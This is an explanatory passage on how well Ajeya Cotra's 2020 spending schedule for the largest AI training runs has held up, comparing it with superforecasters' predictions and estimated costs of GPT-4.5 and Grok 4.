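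The model allows a run at the ceiling in any of those later years. Heim instead describes the limit as spending up to 1 percent of GDP for up to five years, which is closer to the length of a megaproject. The difference matters little for the forecast, because a developer needs only one successful run.

Once spending reaches its ceiling, most further growth in affordable computation has to come from the other two inputs, and algorithmic progress does not last much longer. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce the computation required by a factor of 100 to 100,000 from its 2020 level, depending on the anchor. She also assumed that this requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, so progress would reach those limits between about 2040 and 2053.

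In the model, the price of computation can fall until a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP, 2.5 million times the figure for 2025. If the price halved every two and a half years without slowing, it would reach this limit in about 2078.

The table shows how many doublings each input contributes in three 25-year periods. It assumes that each input follows a logistic curve and that spending initially doubles every two years. For algorithmic progress, it uses what Cotra expected for the middle of the three neural network anchors, which carries the most weight. For that anchor, the requirement halves every two years and can fall by at most a factor of 1,000.

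| Period | Spending | Price of computation | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2050 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 2050–2075 | 1.2 | 9.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 2075–2100 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0 |

The total falls from about 26 doublings in the first period to 11 in the second and 3 in the third. While all three inputs grow at full speed, a developer gains a factor of 100 in under five years. After spending and algorithms level off, the same gain takes about 15 years. Once prices also stop falling, it would take more than 150 years from economic growth alone.

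Whether the slowdown matters therefore depends on how much computation a transformative model needs. The median for the middle neural network anchor is 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and about 3e31 once algorithmic progress reaches its limit. On these curves, a developer could afford that much computation in about 2045 with the two-year doubling time, or a year or two later with 2.5 years. Spending is still below the ceiling then, so the ceiling has only a modest effect on the date. But if the requirement were 100 times as large, the developer would have to wait until around 2060, mostly for chips to get cheaper.

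#### Can falling prices carry the forecast?

The forecast relies most on falling prices in the decades for which Cotra trusted her price estimates least. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra calls the price forecast "most solid and plausible out to ~2040 or so" and much more likely to be wrong after that. Increased spending and better algorithms make most of their contribution before or soon after that date.

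*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements behind the earlier part of the price forecast. Cotra expected more efficient transistors to give a factor of about 3, and chips designed for deep learning to give another factor of 6. She then added three factors of 2 for savings that become possible when chip designs change more slowly, such as spreading research costs over more years of sales. Together these would make computation 144 times cheaper over about 20 years, or one halving every 2.8 years, which is close to the model's rate. Prices would still have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000 to reach the model's limit, through improvements that she did not itemize.

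Her most immediate candidate was optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals and which several companies were already developing. Three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing seemed more distant to her. She said she would bet that prices would eventually fall below the model's limit, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. If so, the near-standstill after 2075 is too pessimistic, but these technologies were still unproven.

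One commenter on the model suggested that chips may have become cheaper partly because investment in them kept growing. If so, the price of computation would fall more slowly once spending levels off, around the 2040s. The model would miss this effect because it treats spending and the price of computation as independent. The strength of the effect would depend on the whole market for chips, since the largest training run accounts for only part of demand. Chip sales could keep growing after spending on that run leveled off, especially if companies needed more and more chips to serve their customers.

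The model's results reflect this slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the probability that a developer can afford enough computation rises by about 39 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, but by only 31 points over the next fifty years. This is partly because most of the more likely computation requirements are already affordable by mid-century. Cotra thought the model underestimated the chances of transformative AI over these longer periods, since researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

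## Has spending followed the schedule so far?

As far as outsiders can tell, spending has fallen short of the schedule. The schedule starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025, or about $1.24 billion adjusted for inflation since 2020. The most expensive known run that year, for xAI's language model Grok 4, cost an estimated $490 million, about two fifths of Cotra's inflation-adjusted figure. But her forecast was much closer than those of the superforecasters who considered the same question in 2022.

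### What did the superforecasters expect?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk. Participants worked in teams and exchanged arguments in writing. One question asked how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar used forecasts from this question and two others, on chip prices and algorithmic progress, to replace inputs in Cotra's model. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions.

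Each participant gave a median and several other percentiles. The low and high columns in the table show the group's median answers for the 5th and 95th percentiles, which Hadshar treats as a 90 percent range. For the model's results, "low" combines low spending with expensive chips and slow algorithmic progress, and "high" combines the opposite values. The 2050 costs are calculated from the first two rows, except that Cotra's figure assumes growth gradually slows.

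| | Low | Median | High | Cotra, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by the end of 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million | $1 billion (in 2025) |
| Doubling time of spending | 11.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Largest run in 2050 | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion | $345 billion |
| Computation affordable by 2030 | 1 percent | 3 percent | 6 percent | 8 percent |
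| By 2050 | 7 percent | 20 percent | 32 percent | 46 percent |
| By 2100 | 31 percent | 60 percent | 71 percent | 78 percent |

Even at the high end, the superforecasters did not expect a $1 billion run until about 2050, 25 years after Cotra's date. Their doubling time of 8.4 years is an average over the whole period. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, so they expected spending to double every four years until then and about every 12 or 13 years afterward.

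Cotra and the superforecasters differ much more on spending than on prices. For 2050, her forecast for the cost of the largest run is over a thousand times the superforecasters' median, while her forecast for computation per dollar is only about nine times theirs. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, although their question covered only image classification. They would probably have rejected the model itself. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with their inputs.

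Several teams thought growth in spending was already ending. One cited Carey's 2018 estimate of how soon OpenAI's trend would become unaffordable. Another, worried about the shortage of text, predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been spending for status and that their companies would soon stop them. Others expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to hold costs down after 2030.

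The forecasters who expected higher spending argued that AI was only beginning to make money and that developers would reinvest as its value grew. Like Cotra, they started from what a company or government could afford rather than from the cost of recent models.

Relying on recent models was risky because the question also covered unreleased ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still under way, but did not release it until March 2023. Epoch AI later estimated its cost at about $50 million, so OpenAI had probably spent more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, $35 million, before they submitted their final answers. Hadshar found no sign in their written arguments that they had considered unreleased models. Multiplying their median by two to eight, Cotra's range for such models, would have given a forecast of $70 million to $280 million.

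The experts' forecasts were around an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's. But only five or six of the experts specialized in AI, so their forecasts are little evidence of what people in the field expected.

### Revised forecasts

Cotra herself expressed doubts about a $1 billion run by 2025 in August 2022, while the tournament was under way. But in the same update she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

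In her 2023 personal assessment, Hadshar started with spending of $650 million in 2025, which she described as a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million and best guess of $1 billion. With Hadshar's doubling time of three years, spending would pass $1 billion near the end of 2026 and reach about $21 billion in 2040. Her other inputs included faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's, so the model still produced a 53 percent probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46 percent.

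### What have the largest runs cost?

The most expensive training run of 2024 was probably OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips, because it had better evidence for these than for the total FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million.

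Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. But Epoch AI presents these ends as 10th and 90th percentiles, and the true values are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end. If the errors are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that the run cost between about $200 million and $750 million, and about a 3 percent chance that it cost more than $1 billion.

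The best candidate for 2025 is Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. This works out to $1.99 per chip-hour, about the usual rental price. The number of chip-hours is less certain, because Epoch AI estimated it from what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, using assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $370 million to $740 million.

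In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *The price of the frontier*, by the business writer Dror Poleg, charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database over time, also up to July 2026. It puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. These are amortized costs, which cover energy and the part of the hardware's life that each run uses up.

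Spending may have kept growing after Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used 2.5e27 FLOP and cost nearly $2 billion, even if each dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation. Either growth slowed sharply or developers stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of the largest runs.

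Company budgets suggest that missing information is at least part of the explanation. GPT-4.5 accounted for 5 to 6 percent of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. If one run took the same share of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed for 2026, it would cost about $2.8 billion. The share may have fallen as more computation went to customers and experiments, but a $1 billion run would need only 2 percent of the budget. It is therefore more likely than not that some developer will complete a run of that size in 2026, although there is no published estimate of one.

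The schedule's projected spending also rises by 2026, to between $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion depending on the doubling time, or about $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion after adjusting for inflation.

### Has any run reached $1 billion?

The schedule counts only the cost of renting computation for a single run, and no known run had reached $1 billion on that measure by the end of 2025. On broader measures, developers had already passed $1 billion. Buying the chips in the GPT-4.5 cluster alone would have cost $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion at $33,000 each. Cotra estimated that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, which would put the full cost at $780 million to $3.9 billion for GPT-4.5 and $1 billion to $4.9 billion for Grok 4.

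Public datasets can mix these definitions. For example, Our World in Data republishes cost estimates by Epoch AI that include separate figures for hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. A total that includes salaries is a poor test of the schedule because the schedule excludes them.

The next table compares the forecasts with the estimated rental costs of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The 2025 comparisons treat the forecasts as 2020 dollars and adjust for inflation.

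| Forecast | Predicted cost of the largest run | Estimated cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million by 2024 | $390 million | About 10 times too low |
| Superforecasters, high end | $70 million by 2024 | $390 million | About 5 times too low |
| Cotra, conservative | $300 million in 2025 | $490 million | 1.3 times too low |
| Hadshar | $650 million in 2025 | $490 million | 1.6 times too high |
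| Cotra, best guess | $1 billion in 2025 | $490 million | 2.5 times too high |

The result falls between Cotra's two values, closer to the conservative one. An unreleased run in 2025 could still change that. If OpenAI spent the same share of its 2025 budget on one run as it had on GPT-4.5, that run would have cost just under $1 billion.

Spending grew more slowly up to 2025 than Cotra expected, especially at the start. She thought it quite likely that a developer would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-4 finished training eight months later, and renting the hardware for it would have cost only about $60 million. From GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 to Grok 4 five years later, the cost of the largest known run doubled about every nine months, rather than the projected six.

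### Why was the computation forecast closer?

Cotra predicted that the largest run of 2025 would use 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5e26, so the model was nearly right about computation even though its spending figure was too high. The chip-hours provide a rough check on the Grok 4 figure. At the H100's peak speed, which Epoch AI puts at 9.89e14 operations a second, 246 million hours would yield 8.8e26 FLOP. Grok 4 would have needed 57 percent of that, which is somewhat above the 50 percent utilization that Cotra assumed in 2022, but not implausible.

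Computation has become cheaper than Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020. Grok 4's developer got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, two and a half times her figure of 4e17. At her price, the same run would have cost $1.25 billion. Her errors on spending and price were in opposite directions and almost canceled out.

Cotra's 2022 revision, to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, made the price forecast less accurate by this measure. The revised figure is nearly four times what the Grok 4 estimate implies. With it and her original $1 billion in spending, the model would have predicted a run more than seven times the size of Grok 4. A developer that owned its chips might pay less than the rental price, but an H100 running at half its peak speed would have to cost under 50 cents an hour to reach the revised figure.

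The near match in computation matters more to the model's forecast of transformative AI than the overestimate of spending. The match is weaker evidence for the spending schedule, because a developer reached the predicted computation for much less money than predicted.

### Alexander's review and the 2025 scorecard

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged Cotra's spending forecast fairly accurate. In his review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he wrote that Cotra expected willingness to spend to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, while Epoch AI's data showed a factor of 1.7. He thought the model's dates were too late mainly because algorithmic progress had improved efficiency by about 200 percent a year, rather than the 30 percent Cotra expected.

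The comparison comes from a scorecard that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was testing a different model, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's work. Instead of a single input for the cost of the largest run, Davidson's model has separate growth rates for the share of world output spent on chips and the share of those chips used in training. Crox raised the second rate but left the first unchanged because the AI boom had not yet greatly increased chip production.

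Alexander's table similarly has one row for spending on chips and data centers and another for how much of that capacity companies devote to training frontier models. Cotra's schedule combines the two, so the 1.7 is not comparable with her 1.4.

The review's other figures imply a comparable rate. It reports that the computation available for training grew 3.6 times a year. Crox uses 35 percent a year for improvements in hardware efficiency, and dividing 3.6 by 1.35 gives growth of about 2.7 times a year in the cost of a run. This is far above 1.4 and close to both the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and the 2.5 times that Crox gives in his text for growth in companies' spending.

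The periods also differ. Cotra's 1.4-fold annual growth applies only from 2025, and she thought spending would have to grow about fourfold a year before then. Epoch AI's data mostly cover those earlier years, when costs grew more slowly than she expected, so they can't be used to test her growth rate for the later period.

Some evidence suggests that the schedule is too low. In a study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the largest machines had doubled every year, and calculated that the leading machine in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars if this continued. If a $200 billion machine lasted four years, a 100-day training run would use up about $14 billion of its value. The schedule projects only $4 billion to $5.7 billion for 2030, before inflation. Anthropic's entire computing budget has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10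 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But the cost of the largest training run does not have to grow as fast as supercomputer costs or Anthropic's computing budget, and the highest known cost of a run has not risen since Grok 4.

### Has AI investment passed 1 percent of GDP?

Investment by the largest technology companies is already well above 1 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital expenditure at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. That is an annual rate of $624 billion, or about 2 percent of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. If spending kept rising by 11 percent a quarter, the total for 2026 would be about $735 billion, or 2.3 percent. Epoch AI projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. These percentages indicate scale only roughly, because some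 of the money pays for buildings and equipment abroad or for purposes other than AI.

The spending ceiling is also 1 percent of GDP, but it applies to a single run. Grok 4 cost about 0.0016 percent of US GDP, so a run at the ceiling would cost over 600 times as much. Spending would have to double more than nine times to get there, whereas Cotra expected eight doublings to remain in 2025.

The equipment included in the industry's total spending lasts longer than any single training run and belongs to competing companies. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computation does not go to the leading developers.

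One training run can use only a small part of a company's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could supply all the chip-hours for Grok 4 in six days. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 billion run would occupy those chips for about twelve days.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If its equipment lasted four years, a training run that used the whole site for 100 days would cost about $2.8 billion. A developer would need more than a hundred such sites to reach the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP on one run of that length.

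Growth in total investment may not be enough to bring a run near the ceiling, which is about half of what the largest technology companies were investing per year in early 2026. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend more on savings and outside funding.
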